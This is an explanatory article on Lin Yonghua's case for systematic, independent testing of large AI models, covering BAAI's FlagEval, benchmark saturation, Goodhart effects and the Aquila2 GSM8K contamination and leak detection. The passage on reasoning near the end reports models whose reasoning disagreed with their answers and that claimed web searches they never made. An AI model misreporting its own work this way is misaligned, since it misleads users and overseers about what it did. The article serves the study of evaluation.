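# Lin Yonghua's case for systematic and independent evaluation of large AI models

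## Lin Yonghua and how large models are tested

Lin Yonghua (林咏华) is vice president and chief engineer of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI, 智源研究院), a non-profit institute that trains AI models and runs FlagEval, a platform for testing them. In June 2023, about half a year after ChatGPT appeared, she gave a public lecture in Shanghai on large models. These are AI models with billions of parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), which learn from very large amounts of data and can do many tasks. She argued that anyone who trains a large model must keep firm control of the data and the evaluation.

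Lin specializes in the computing systems that AI runs on. Before joining BAAI, she directed IBM Research China and was an IBM Distinguished Engineer. Her 2025 speaker biography for PyTorch Day China, a developers' conference, lists nearly two decades of work on system architecture, cloud computing, AI systems and computer vision. She also chairs a group on standards for large-model evaluation at the IEEE, an international engineers' association. Her engineering background shows in the lecture, where she compared the foundation model (the general model from which developers make chat and specialist models) to a computer's central processor.

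China's science ministry and the Beijing city government supported BAAI's founding in November 2018. The institute receives public funding from Beijing, and its founding members include AI companies, universities and research institutes. Lin said in 2023 that it had nearly 200 full-time research staff. In March 2025 the US Commerce Department alleged that BAAI had developed technology for military purposes and added it to the Entity List, which restricts exports to listed organisations.

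BAAI still builds AI systems as well as testing them. At its annual conference in June 2026, it released four agents (AI programs that carry out multi-step tasks on their own), including one that helps doctors read heart scans, according to Zheng Cuiying's (郑萃颖, 2026) newspaper report, *AI进化加速 智能体迎来应用落地期*. It also released a "world model", meant to predict how a physical scene will develop. At the same event, BAAI's president, Wang Zhongyuan, called for shared benchmarks for world models, which would also apply to the institute's own new product.

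### How a large model is made

A chatbot goes through at least two stages of training. The first and most expensive is pre-training. The model processes an enormous body of text and, at each point, assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. If it assigns probability p to the token that actually follows, its penalty is −log p, which is about 0.7 for a probability of one half and about 4.6 for one in a hundred. The training program then adjusts the model's parameters slightly to lower the penalty, and repeats this throughout the text.

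The first stage produces a foundation model, which has most of the finished product's knowledge but only continues text. If asked for the capital of France, it may continue with a list of more geography questions. The second stage, instruction fine-tuning, corrects this by training the model further on a much smaller set of requests paired with good responses.

Lin compared the stages of training to a person's education. Pre-training was like an undergraduate degree, and fine-tuning was like the training a new employee gets on the job. Between the two, a developer who wants a model for medicine or law can continue training the foundation model on that profession's texts, which is something like graduate study. She pointed out that ChatGPT is a chat model and seems good at everything because its makers fine-tuned it on a great many instructions. BAAI had just produced its own foundation model,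 Aquila, and a chat model, AquilaChat, which has seven billion parameters.

A business can also skip fine-tuning and put its instructions into each prompt. Lin doubted that this would be enough for real products. The model keeps nothing from a prompt once it has answered, so the business has to resend the same instructions with every call, and they tend to get longer.

Developers test a large model throughout its development. In Lin's account, they start fine-tuning once pre-training is stable, then repeatedly test and adjust the model. The best version goes to a red team, a group of people who act as users and ask the model awkward or malicious questions. For instance, a red-teamer might ask it for a message that would trick a pensioner into giving away a bank password.

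### How a model is scored

Most testing relies on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a scoring rule, so that different models take the same test. The Chinese online guide *模型评估* ("Model evaluation") divides common methods into those that score models on benchmarks and those that rely on judgement. Lin made roughly the same distinction between objective and subjective evaluation.

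In objective evaluation a computer compares the model's answers with known ones. Multiple choice is the simplest form. MMLU, a widely used benchmark, has about 16,000 such questions in 57 subjects, as *模型评估* describes it. A question of this type would be:

> Which organ produces insulin? (A) the liver (B) the pancreas (C) the kidney (D) the spleen

The program checks for B, and the model's score is the share of questions it gets right. With four options, a model that guesses at random scores about 25 per cent, so a result of 40 per cent is less impressive than it looks.

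Objective tests can also use open-ended questions, as long as a program can check the answers. The BAAI FlagEval Team's *FlagEval Findings Report* (2025), to which Lin contributed, used new questions from university courses with published solutions. The testers mostly kept questions with a short answer that a program could match, and threw out those that nearly every model could solve. This left 41 questions, which suggests that good test material takes a lot of work to produce. They ran each question four times because the same model can answer differently from one run to the next.

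Subjective evaluation covers questions that have no answer key. An examiner might ask for an 800-character essay on whether technology has given people more control over their time. In Lin's own example, AquilaChat wrote that day's essay from the gaokao, China's university entrance examination, in under ten seconds. A reader has to judge the quality of such an essay, and the lecture as printed includes no marks for this one.

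To make such judgements comparable, evaluators usually break them into separate qualities. *LLMEval* (2023), a study of evaluation methods, had both people and OpenAI's model GPT-4 rate answers for accuracy, informativeness, fluency, coherence and harmlessness. Both ranked GPT-4 first and its predecessor GPT-3.5 second, but GPT-4 rated fluency much more leniently. It gave one weak model, ChatYuan-Large, an average fluency score of 2.85, compared with 2.46 from people, who gave the best model in the study only 2.87.

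Either kind of evaluation can be used to build a leaderboard, a public ranking of models. Some leaderboards sort models by benchmark score. Others collect votes: a user types a request, such as a plan for a three-day trip to Xi'an with parents who tire easily, and picks the better of two models' answers, shown side by side. *FlagEval-Arena* (Zheng, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) describes BAAI's platform for such comparisons.

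Many such sites turn votes into a ranking using a method borrowed from chess. Each model has a rating R, and the expected chance that model A beats model B is 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400)). If A leads by 100 points, it should win about 64 per cent of the time, so users would still prefer the lower-ranked model's answer in more than a third of comparisons.

### FlagEval

In 2023 BAAI launched FlagEval, whose Chinese name, 天秤, means a pair of scales. In her June lecture, Lin described it as 22 test sets in Chinese and English, some objective and some subjective, with more than 80,000 items in all.

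Its design separates the capability under test, the task that brings it out and the metric that scores it. *Evaluating Large Language Models* (2023), a survey of the field, identified this as new, since earlier suites tended to tie a fixed task to each capability. The separation lets an evaluator test one capability, such as reasoning, across several tasks and score each task both for accuracy and for how well the answers hold up when the question is reworded. Developers could submit their own models, and a team of expert annotators marked the open-ended answers by hand.

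BAAI also wrote tests that have no English original, including C-SEM, which covers the meaning of Chinese words and sentences. Part of it tests words with several senses. For example, a model might be asked whether the verb 打 means the same thing in 打电话 (to make a phone call) as in 打篮球 (to play basketball). A 2024 copy of BAAI's project description on Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, lists both C-SEM and a set of 1,963 prompts for image generators, which covers known weak points such as hands and facial features. By then the platform covered images and audio as well as text. It also covered training and compression methods, so researchers could test a technique as well as a finished model.

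Ecosyste.ms' *FlagEval evaluation platform* reproduces a newer version of the description, which puts FlagEval's scale as of April 2025 at over 800 models from around the world, more than 40 capability dimensions, five major tasks and four categories of metrics. These figures can't be compared with Lin's to calculate growth, because hers counted questions rather than models or abilities. They do show that FlagEval's purpose had changed from providing a collection of test sets to running an ongoing survey of the world's models, with two long reports on the results in 2024.

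BAAI also added new testing methods. In November 2024 it opened an arena in which models debate one another in English, Chinese, Arabic and Korean. The announcement, Hugging Face's *Letting Large Models Debate* (2024), justified the format by citing the limitations and biases of fixed tests and user votes. *FlagEvalMM* (2025) added a framework for testing models that interpret or generate images and video. On 24 November 2026 BAAI launched REAL, a platform and test system for AI that acts in the physical world, for example in factories and warehouses. According to Eastmoney's news report on the launch, *智源推出REAL平台，构建物理AI真实智能“标尺”* (东方财富网, 2026), single demonstrations and leaderboard ranks could by then hardly measure competence in such places.

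The Shanghai AI Laboratory runs a platform comparable to FlagEval. Its team writes in *OpenCompass* (2026) that inconsistent criteria and scattered data still make it hard to test models efficiently across many fields. China's Standardization Administration (国家标准化管理委员会, 2025) has also published a national standard for testing large models, *人工智能 大模型 第2部分*, which groups its measures into understanding and generation.

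### The Shanghai lecture

Lin explained her reasons for this testing in a lecture at East China Normal University on 20 June 2023. The lecture opened a series on digital technology run by the newspaper Wen Hui Bao, and philosophers and computer scientists joined the discussion afterwards. More than 7,600 people watched online. The newspaper printed an edited text on 29 June as Li Nian (李念, 2023), *大模型引领AI新十年，如何潮涨不落* (how large models can lead a new decade of AI without the tide going out again). Lin was speaking to a general audience, and evaluation was the fourth of five themes, so she asserted much that a technical paper would have to demonstrate.

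In the lecture, Lin described the history of testing in four steps. For a decade or two, evaluators had mostly tested whether AI could understand, for example by recognising what an image shows. Then models began to generate text and pictures, and people had to judge the results. By 2023 users expected knowledge and cognition from models, and some wanted a model that thinks like a human being, which Lin considered even harder to assess. The 2025 national standard takes its two headings from the first two steps. That fits her point that the last two are harder to measure, though a standard may also leave things out because nobody has agreed on them yet.

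Lin has since turned to another subject in public. In an interview after a computing conference on 17 October 2026, which Gao Ya (高雅, 2026) published in *对话智源研究院副院长林咏华*, she spoke as the initiator of FlagOS, open-source software that lets the same AI model run on many kinds of chip. At the time, FlagOS covered the products of 21 chip makers. Lin argued that competition between large models now extends to the system software underneath them, but she did not discuss how to evaluate the models. The 2023 lecture therefore remains the fullest statement of her views on testing. BAAI's teams have published more since, but much of that work is not hers.

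Lin argues that developers have to evaluate a foundation model throughout training rather than wait until the end, because it is so expensive to train and passes so many of its abilities and faults on to the products built from it. They need a range of tests because a large model does many different things. Tests that a computer can mark are poor at showing how well a model writes, so people have to judge as well, even though their judgements are hard to keep consistent and the AI tools that might help them were still very inaccurate on many test cases. Many of the examination questions used to test a model's knowledge have leaked into the training data, which skews the scores. As models improve, evaluators have to keep extending their tests, and they will need help from other disciplines to assess the most human-like abilities. Lin says much less in the lecture about who should do the evaluating.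 She asks for outsiders only on the red team, whose members should have had no part in developing the model.

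## Evaluation as a guide for training and industry choices

Lin told her Shanghai audience that a developer has to manage both the data and the evaluation when training a model. Her first reason was the cost of training. According to Li Nian's text of the lecture, she said computing for a model with 30 billion parameters cost about 100,000 yuan a day, and the whole project, including data, staff and testing, cost about 20 million yuan (roughly $2.8 million at the time). She put the cost of a model with more than 100 billion parameters at 40 million yuan or more.

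If corrupted text gets into the training data and nobody notices for ten days, the developer may have to go back to a copy of the model saved before the fault. It would then lose ten days of computing, which is 1 million yuan or 5 per cent of the 20 million. Regular tests reduce this loss. With a test every ten days, a fault that starts at a random moment goes unnoticed for five days on average and costs 500,000 yuan. Daily tests would reduce that to 50,000. Tests also use computing, so testing too often would cost more than it saves.

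Lin gave only round figures, and her prices date from 2023. She also didn't describe any fault that BAAI had caught this way. But her argument still holds wherever a round of tests costs much less than the training it might save.

### Lin's sequence of checks

Lin was vaguest about pre-training, where most of the money goes. She said developers must watch every detail and correct problems promptly, but she didn't name any tests. A partly trained model can already answer short questions, so a developer can save a copy at intervals and test it on questions that a computer can score. If the scores fall, the developer can inspect the most recent training data before spending more.

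Repeated tests during fine-tuning, including some marked by people, then help the team decide what to adjust and which version to give the red team for hostile questioning. This order saves effort because the slowest check comes last and covers only one version, but some faults surface very late. Lin said that the foundation model largely determines whether a product's output is biased or harmful. If the red team finds such a fault, the developer has already paid for the pre-training that caused it.

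That is one reason she paired evaluation with data. She said over 99 per cent of BAAI's Chinese training text came from websites based in China, and that the content was more reliable because these sites were officially registered. Registration shows who runs a site, but a registered site can still publish mistakes.

### Monitoring Aquila2

BAAI checked its later models during pre-training. *Aquila2 Technical Report* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024), which Lin did not co-author, describes HeuriMentor, a system BAAI used to train models of 7, 34 and 70 billion parameters. One part of the system collects, filters and mixes the data, another trains the model on the current mixture, and a third monitors the result. When progress stalls, the team changes the mixture and continues training.

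The monitor tracks the loss (the average penalty for poor predictions), scores on test tasks, and how fast the model's parameters are changing. For this last measure, the team takes a saved copy i of the model and calculates how widely one type of parameter is spread in each layer. That gives a curve across the layers, S_i. The rate of change between two successive copies is

F(S_i, S_{i+1}) / (T_{i+1} − T_i)

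where T is the number of tokens processed so far, in billions, and F is the Fréchet distance between the curves. One can picture F as the shortest lead that would let two people walk along the two curves from start to finish without turning back. A shrinking result means that the model is settling down, though it could be settling into bad habits as easily as good ones.

The monitoring did catch a fault of the kind Lin had in mind. Early in training, the loss jumped unexpectedly, more often in the 70-billion-parameter model than in the 34-billion one. The team blamed noisy, low-quality text and saw far fewer jumps after cleaning the data. It did this without going back to an earlier copy of the model, so it kept the training it had already done. The 1 million yuan lost in the example above is therefore closer to a worst case.

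The results also support Lin's warning against relying on a single indicator. At one point the 34-billion model's loss dropped sharply with no immediate gain on the test tasks, and the team attributed the drop to the type of text in use at the time. The larger model's loss was consistently lower than the smaller model's, but it averaged 66.5 on the final tests, compared with 72.2 for the smaller model. Because the budget ran short, the larger model had trained on about 1.3 trillion tokens, while the smaller one had trained on 1.9 trillion.

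It is harder to say how much HeuriMentor itself helped. Zhang and colleagues credit it with faster training and better models, and point out that the loss fell faster after changes to the data. But that may be because the new text was easier to predict, as their own example suggests. They also note that the 34-billion-parameter model scored higher on average than Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 2. Those models were trained on different data, with a different balance of Chinese and English, so the gap can't be attributed to monitoring. A proper trial would train the same model twice on the same budget, once with the adjustments and once without. By Lin's figures, that would cost about another 20 million yuan.

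### Choosing a model for a trade

Lin's second reason is that companies need to know a foundation model's strengths before they commit to building on it. In the early years of deep learning, a company trained its own model from scratch. Later it could adapt a small ready-made one, and by 2023 it could send requests to someone else's large model. Each change made AI cheaper to adopt and made the product's quality depend more on whoever trained the foundation model. Jiang Zhenhui, Li Jiaxin and Miao Xiaoyu (蒋镇辉、李佳欣、苗霄宇, 2024) make a similar case in *中文语境下的人工智能大语言模型评测*, a comparison of 14 models in Chinese. They argue that test results help users choose a model and help developers see where they trail their competitors.

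A buyer might not notice that a model recalls its training text poorly. Lin said that a model of any size retains only a few per cent of text it has been trained on two or three times. This eases the worry that it will reproduce copyrighted articles at length. But it also means that a hospital that trains a model on its drug guidelines can't assume the model will recall them. The hospital would have to question the model on the guidelines to find out.

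Lin also considered invented answers a serious risk in medicine, finance and law. She said they occur because some training text is wrong or decades out of date, and because the data often never contained the fact in question. Jiang Zhenhui, Lu Yi and colleagues (蒋镇辉、鲁艺等) later tested 37 American and Chinese models for this in *警惕 AI“信口开河”*. They separated answers that contradict the facts from answers that depart from the material or instructions the user supplied. Overall, the models were better at avoiding the second kind of error. A law firm might therefore reasonably trust a model to summarise a contract the firm supplies, and still get invented precedents when it asks for case law.

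Licences kept businesses from using some models, however well they scored. Lin counted 39 open-source language models released abroad between January and May 2023, of which 16 allowed direct commercial use. Of 11 released in China, only one chat model had a commercial licence. The market has since changed, and BAAI had an interest in the matter because it was promoting its own commercially usable models. Still, checking a licence is quick, so it makes sense to do it before paying for tests.

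Even an accurate overall score may be a poor guide for a particular industry, because it is usually an average over many tasks, while a company may care about only two of them. In the results that Zhang and colleagues report, Alibaba's Qwen-14B and Llama 2 70B have almost the same average, 67.7 and 68.0. Yet Qwen leads by 84.7 to 66.0 on ChID, a test of Chinese idioms, and trails by 68.3 to 75.2 on RAFT, a test of sorting texts into practical categories. A Chinese publisher may therefore have reason to choose Qwen, while a department that sorts English-language complaints may have reason to choose Llama.

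Many industries also have tasks that no general test includes. In June 2025, IEEE approved a project to write a guide for evaluating language models in the electric power industry. In November it approved another for manufacturing, which will set requirements for both test data and methods. *A Standardized Framework for Evaluating Language Quality of Chinese Large Language Models* proposes a common core with additions for each sector, which companies could use as an acceptance test before deployment.

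### Common rules for comparison

Buyers can compare results more easily if testers follow the same rules. Lin chairs the IEEE group writing one set of rules, P3419, the *Standard for Large Language Model Evaluation*. IEEE authorised the project on 21 September 2023, three months after the Shanghai lecture. It had not yet become a standard in January 2026, and it is not among the new standards that IEEE approved in February or between June and September 2026.

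The plan for P3419 separates capabilities, tasks and metrics, as FlagEval does, and covers training methods as well as finished models. BAAI's experience with this design is a good reason to build on it. BAAI would also benefit if its own approach became an international standard. A separate group under Dahua Lin has already completed an IEEE standard in the field, *Standard for Framework and Process for Large-Scale Deep Learning Model Evaluation* (2025).

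China's voluntary national standard GB/T 45288.2—2025 took effect on 28 February 2025. According to the Standardization Administration, more than a hundred models and leaderboards had appeared, and users were struggling to judge the products. BAAI helped draft the standard, as did Baidu, Huawei, Alibaba and other companies that sell large models. Lin is not listed among the individual drafters.

The standard requires at least 200 test items for each ability. Testers must run the test three times, average the results, and refresh the questions regularly. They may test harder abilities, such as mathematical reasoning and writing code, only after a model has passed the basic ones.

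With 200 questions, a model's score still depends a fair amount on which questions were chosen. If a model can answer a share p of all possible questions, its score on n random ones has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n). For p = 0.6 and n = 200, that is about 3.5 percentage points, so a gap of two or three points between models is weak evidence that one is better. Averaging three runs on the same questions reduces the variation between runs, but not the error from the choice of questions.

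A larger gap is that the standard sets rules for test data but does not supply the questions. Two laboratories can both comply, use different questions and rank the same models differently. China's AI standards committee seems to think more work is needed here, since SESEC's *SACSC42 2nd Standards Week 2025* (2026) lists a benchmark for evaluating large models among the committee's priorities for July 2025. Specialist users also need more than the standard provides. It covers medicine mainly as common medical knowledge, one item under general question answering, so a hospital would learn very little from the results.

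### When the test becomes the target

If developers use a test to steer training, they may end up improving the score more than the model. A measure becomes less reliable once people aim for it, which economists call Goodhart's law. Developers can cause this without cheating, just by repeatedly making whatever changes raise the score.

An experiment in the Aquila2 report shows the effect, although the team designed it to study how well models generalise. The researchers trained four models on general instructions, then trained them again with added examples of the task types in an easy test. A second, harder test covered the same abilities. For instance, it had equations with two unknowns instead of one. The figures are percentages of correct answers.

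| Model | Easy test, general training | Easy test, with added examples | Hard test, general training | Hard test, with added examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 46.8 | 63.4 | 45.3 | 52.1 |
| InternLM 20B | 51.8 | 65.3 | 47.6 | 51.3 |
| Aquila2 34B | 57.9 | 70.4 | 54.0 | 56.1 |
| Aquila2 70B | 57.9 | 70.3 | 59.0 | 56.6 |

The added examples raised every model's score on the easy test by at least 12 points. Scores on the hard test rose by at most 7 points, and the largest Aquila2 model's score fell. A developer who looked only at the easy test would have greatly overestimated the improvement.

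Choosing the highest-scoring of several versions also inflates the reported score. If ten versions of a model each had a true ability of 60 per cent and made independent errors on a 200-question test, the best score would average about 65 per cent through luck alone. In practice the effect is smaller because the versions resemble one another and answer the same questions, but it grows as the developer tries more versions.

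The usual remedy is to keep two sets of tests. Developers use one as often as they like during training and save the other, whose questions they have never seen, for the end. A model that scored well on the first set by luck has no advantage on the second. This only works if the final test is not used during development, because a team that sees the result, adjusts the model and tries again has turned it into another development test. BAAI did not keep the two fully separate with Aquila2. Zhang and colleagues used scores from the test suites HELM and LM Evaluation Harness both to follow training and to compare the finished models. They also found that questions from a mathematics test had leaked into the training data.

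Outsiders can't check a test they can't see. The Shanghai AI Laboratory's evaluation team tried a compromise for its own leaderboard. According to OpenCompass' *CompassBench 介绍* (2024), the team would from July 2024 publish the scoring rules and sample questions. If the remaining questions stay private, developers can't memorise them, but they can still train on similar tasks, and the Aquila2 experiment suggests that this alone can raise a score considerably.

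It also helps to pick a measure worth aiming for. A coding test, for example, could grade AI-written changes to software on whether the project's maintainer would accept them. A change can pass every automatic check and still be too hard to read or maintain. Training a model to do well on this test would at least push it towards code that people want to use. But maintainers differ in what they accept, and a bank choosing a coding model would still have to try it on the bank's own software.

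## Why test scores mislead

A bank that picks a model by its published test scores can choose badly even if no developer has trained a model specifically to do well on the tests. The leading models may all score so high that a test no longer distinguishes them, which testers call saturation. Some of the test questions may have been in a model's training data, which is called contamination. The bank may also rely on a single number that leaves out what the bank most needs to know. Lin raised all three problems in Shanghai, in a sentence or two each and without figures.

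### A ruler that keeps getting too short

Lin compared evaluation to a ruler that people must keep lengthening as models improve. In Li Nian's text of the lecture, this comparison introduces Lin's four steps: understanding, generation, cognition and human-like thinking.

A formula from educational testing helps explain why a ruler gets too short. Lei, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *GAOKAO-EVAL*, apply it to AI under its usual name, the Rasch model. If an examinee has ability θ and a question has difficulty b, the chance of a correct answer is

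e^(θ − b) / (1 + e^(θ − b))

When an examinee's ability equals a question's difficulty, the chance of a correct answer is 50 per cent, and one more unit of ability raises it to 73 per cent. When ability is already four units above difficulty, one more unit raises the chance only from 98.2 to 99.3 per cent. The score barely moves, and a few mistakes in the answer key could hide the improvement entirely.

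The comparison to a ruler has a weakness, because a longer ruler still measures the same thing. Harder questions can extend a test of understanding, but they can't make it measure writing or human-like thinking.

New tests can also become too easy for models within months. *ARC-AGI-3* describes a set of interactive reasoning puzzles that the ARC Prize Foundation launched in March 2026. People could solve all of them, while leading models scored under 1 per cent. By November, eight months later, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 100 per cent, according to an ARC Prize statement that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

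That run used software adapted for OpenAI's models to present the puzzles and carry out the model's moves. With the standard software, the same model scored 70.3 per cent, so the choice of software evidently accounts for almost 30 points. Both figures are legitimate, since a company building a product would also adapt its software to the model. But someone who sees only "100 per cent" can't know that the test is saturated only with the adapted software and is still useful with the standard version.

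BAAI had a similar experience with the university questions it collected for the *FlagEval Findings Report*. After Google released Gemini 3 Pro, the team ran its text questions on the model once, found that it solved most of them, and stopped updating that part of the project. It expected the model to do as well on most text questions that are reasonably cheap to collect and that a computer can mark. The team was more pessimistic than Lin, who assumed that evaluators would keep making their tests harder. It doubted that this kind of test was still worth the money. It went on testing with images, where Gemini 3 Pro had improved a lot but still had clear room for improvement.

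Some of the text questions had been on the web for months before Gemini 3 Pro came out, so the model may have seen them in training. The team thought the model's success was mostly real, because it also did well on newer prompts. But nobody could have told from the score alone whether the model had memorised the test or become too capable for it.

### What leaked questions do to a score

Lin's remark that leaked examination questions skew the results concerned tests of cognition. The size of the distortion is easy to work out if one knows how much has leaked. Suppose a model would get a share a of the questions right on its own, a fraction f of them has leaked, and it gets a share c of the leaked ones right. Its score is then

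(1 − f)a + fc

If a model has a true accuracy of 50 per cent, but 30 per cent of the test questions leaked into its training data and it answers 95 per cent of those correctly, it will score 0.7 × 50 + 0.3 × 95 = 63.5 per cent. It would then rank above a better model that had seen none of the questions and had a true accuracy of 60 per cent. The calculation assumes that the leaked questions are about as hard as the rest.

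The gain is f(c − a), or 13.5 points here. The same leak would add only 3 points for a model with a true accuracy of 85 per cent. Contamination therefore raises the scores of weak models most, which makes the differences between models look smaller than they are.

If testers know which questions have leaked, they can drop them and score the model on the rest, which brings the result back to 50 per cent. This doesn't work if the whole test has leaked, as happened to BAAI.

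### The Aquila2 leak

GSM8K is a widely used benchmark of school arithmetic word problems. One asks how much a babysitter earns for 50 minutes of work at $12 an hour. BAAI tested Aquila2 on GSM8K, the mathematics test whose questions had leaked into the training data.

BAAI's *AquilaChat2-34B*, the public page for one of the models, explains how the test questions got into the training data. A team that BAAI had worked with several times recommended an outside mathematics dataset of over 2 million samples, which contained all 1,319 GSM8K test questions. The data had gone through routine checks for duplicates and quality, but nobody had searched it for test questions. Spot checks would probably have missed them too, because they made up less than 0.07 per cent of the dataset. A random thousand samples would contain fewer than one on average.

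BAAI withdrew the GSM8K score and set out to search all 2 trillion tokens of its training data for other tests. It published its first notice, *Update README.md*, during the search and reported finding no questions so far from MMLU or CMMLU, a comparable test in Chinese. In the later version, BAAI lists 21 tests it looked for, but does not report what it found, explain how it searched, or estimate how much the leak had raised the withdrawn score.

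The case bears out Lin's remark about leaked questions. It also supports her pairing of data and evaluation, because a lapse in checking the data made a test result worthless. It is hard to say how common such leaks are, since most of what outsiders know about this one comes from BAAI. In May 2024 a volunteer, bpHigh, reported the 34-billion-parameter models to a public database of contaminated models. The report, *Add Aquila model series which have gsm8k test set contamination*, cited only BAAI's own notice as evidence. If a developer didn't disclose a leak, its models might not be in the database.

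### Detecting a leak from outside

Researchers can look for leaks without seeing the training data. In *Benchmarking Benchmark Leakage in Large Language Models* (April 2024), Xu, Wang and colleagues tested 31 models on GSM8K and on MATH, a harder mathematics benchmark. They reasoned that a model that has memorised a text should predict its exact wording much better than a paraphrase. They had ChatGPT reword each question and solution three times without changing the mathematics, then compared how well each model predicted the originals and the reworded versions.

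Their main measure was perplexity, which is e raised to the model's average penalty per token. A perplexity of 2 means the model is as unsure, on average, as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. The table gives the perplexities for GSM8K solutions. Developers may use the benchmark's training questions but should not use its test questions.

| Model | Training questions, original | Training questions, reworded | Test questions, original | Test questions, reworded |
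|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aquila2-7B | 2.19 | 5.29 | 3.59 | 5.97 |
| Aquila2-34B | 1.50 | 2.81 | 2.04 | 3.01 |
| Mistral-7B | 3.22 | 3.23 | 3.19 | 3.22 |

Mistral-7B predicted both versions equally well, so it showed no sign of having memorised anything. Both Aquila2 models predicted the original wording far better. The gap was larger on the training questions than on the test questions, and by this comparison Aquila2-7B stood out more than any of the other 30 models.

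To check the method, Xu and colleagues trained Mistral-7B on 1,000 GSM8K questions and held back another 1,000. Before training, the advantage of the original wording was about the same for both groups. Afterwards, it was 15 percentage points larger for the questions used in training. The method therefore detects memorisation, at least when a model has been trained many times on the same questions. But training on one part of a benchmark also adapts a model to the style of the rest, so the figures for test questions can't prove a leak by themselves.

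The researchers also checked individual questions. They gave a model the beginning of a question and its solution, asked for the next five tokens, and repeated this from five starting points. A model that gets every continuation right has probably seen the text. Alibaba's small Qwen-1.8B got all five right for 223 of the GSM8K training questions.

Aquila2-34B reproduced the exact text of none of the 1,319 GSM8K test examples, although BAAI had already confirmed that they were all in the training data. GSM8K puts a row of hash signs before each final answer, but Aquila2-34B consistently wrote "The answer is" instead. Somebody had apparently reformatted the examples before training, which was enough to prevent this check from detecting a known leak. Passing the check is therefore weak evidence that a model wasn't trained on the test data. How BAAI searched its 2 trillion tokens also matters,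 because a search for exact copies could miss reformatted ones.

The Aquila2 models also showed signs of having been trained on MATH. On the benchmark's training questions, the 34-billion-parameter model had a perplexity of 1.11 for the original solutions and 2.34 for reworded ones. MATH is not among the 21 tests on BAAI's list. Xu and colleagues consider it acceptable to train on a benchmark's training questions, but think developers should disclose it, since otherwise readers will compare models trained on those questions with models that weren't. They propose a "Benchmark Transparency Card" on which developers would state which benchmark data they used. This would help when developers use the data deliberately, but less when they include it by accident, because BAAI couldn't have disclosed a leak it didn't know about.

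### New questions and hidden questions

Testers can reduce contamination by using new questions. For the *FlagEval Findings Report*, BAAI's team searched the web for problem sets from courses taught in spring 2025, which were too recent to be in most of the models' training data. It also merged sets of yes-or-no questions into single items, so that a model couldn't get half of them right by guessing. The new questions still used existing types of task. The team also had few questions, and results on the hardest ones varied so much that many comparisons were uncertain.

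Another approach is to keep a large stock of questions private and draw a different sample for each test. Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2025) did this at Fudan University in *LLMEval-Fair*, starting with 78,009 questions from Chinese university examinations. They used a language model to turn these into more than 220,000, for example by making several fill-in-the-blank questions out of one multiple-choice question. Each run used 1,000 questions, about 100 from each of ten subjects, and each model took at least three runs. Between June 2023 and December 2025 they tested nearly 60 models.

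They argue that public tests are severely contaminated, but their evidence is mixed. They blanked out parts of 1,000 questions from each test and counted how many each model could restore. Five of six models restored more questions from C-Eval, a public Chinese benchmark, than from the private set. Qwen3-32B, for instance, restored 72 from C-Eval and 36 from the private set. But o3-mini restored more of the private questions, and Claude Sonnet 4 restored 179 of them, the same number as from the English part of AGIEval, another public benchmark. Models can evidently guess some of the missing words. The private questions also come from real examinations, and copies of some may have been online for years.

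Scores on LLMEval-Fair have saturated too. The best model scored 93.7 out of 100, and other leading models came close to 90. Zhang, Shen and colleagues attribute this ceiling to the limits of current models, but part of it may come from the test, such as errors in the answer key or mistakes by GPT-4o, which marks the responses and scored only 82.5 itself. They have since published all the questions so that others can check and reuse them, but future models can now be trained on them.

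Lin helped to lead a project that combines public and hidden questions. Gao, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *LaoBench*, present a test in Lao, the official language of Laos, with three parts:

- 7,000 multiple-choice questions that anyone can download
- more than 10,000 that the testers keep hidden, returning only overall scores
- 500 public prompts for longer answers

Outsiders can judge the quality of the hidden multiple-choice questions by inspecting 7,000 public ones, which the same kinds of expert wrote by the same method. The split between public and hidden questions could also reveal contamination. Each part has thousands of questions, so chance would rarely produce a gap of more than a couple of points, and a much higher score on the public part would be suspicious. However, the main results cover only the public parts, and Gao and colleagues planned to open the hidden test as an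 online service after publication.

Hidden questions also become less secret with use. To test a model that runs only on its developer's computers, the tester has to send the questions there. Xu and colleagues warn that the developer could keep them for training. LLMEval-Fair reduces the damage by leaving out the answers, but the developer could still work them out.

### What a clean score leaves out

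The gaokao comes close to an ideal fresh test. Its question writers work in isolation for two months, and nobody outside sees the questions until exam day. Lei and colleagues gave the June 2024 papers to models released before the exam, so leaked questions could not explain the results. Fifty-four experienced examiners marked the open answers without knowing that they came from AI.

The AI models still didn't perform like students, who do worse as questions get harder, roughly as the Rasch model predicts. The AI models' success depended much less on difficulty, and they sometimes did about as well on the last question of an exam as on the much easier first one. Their results also varied widely on questions of similar difficulty. The Rasch curve fit their results worse than a flat line at the average score would have.

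If a student scores 60 per cent, a teacher can assume that the student got most of the easy questions right and most of the hard ones wrong. A model that scores 60 per cent may have failed questions that a weak student could answer, because the order of difficulty isn't the same for models as for people. This makes test scores less reliable than Lin's image of a ruler suggests.

This argument has limits. Lei and colleagues estimated difficulty partly from language models' judgements rather than students' marks, and errors in those estimates would also worsen the fit. And a company may not care whether a model fails the way people do, as long as it knows where the model fails.

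LaoBench shows why Lin wanted many tests rather than one overall score. GPT-5 scored 99.5 per cent on school questions about health and the environment, almost level with human experts, but 66.6 per cent on Lao history and development, where the experts scored 99. Claude Opus 4.1 did best on that subject, and Gemini 2.5 Pro was best at translating legal and cultural texts. A publicly downloadable model from Alibaba's Qwen3 family narrowly beat them all at translating texts on international affairs.

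Accuracy scores also measure only whether the final answer is right. When the FlagEval team examined how models reached their answers, it found that some came to one conclusion in their reasoning and gave another in their reply. Others claimed to have searched the web when they had no access to it. Both problems would matter to a law firm, but neither affects the score if the final answer is right.

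Lin didn't always follow her own advice. In the same lecture she said that AquilaChat had achieved the best performance using about half as much training data as other models. The printed text doesn't name the other models or the tests, though the newspaper may have cut those details.

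## Human raters and independent evaluators

Lin insisted on subjective evaluation during fine-tuning because a program can check whether a model has solved an equation, but not whether its letter of condolence has the right tone. In June 2023 she thought only people could do this kind of evaluation. According to Li Nian's text of the lecture, BAAI had tried using ChatGPT alongside its human raters.

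Lin saw problems with both human raters and AI aids, but she gave no figures to show whether the raters' inconsistency or the aids' errors did more harm.

### How far raters agree

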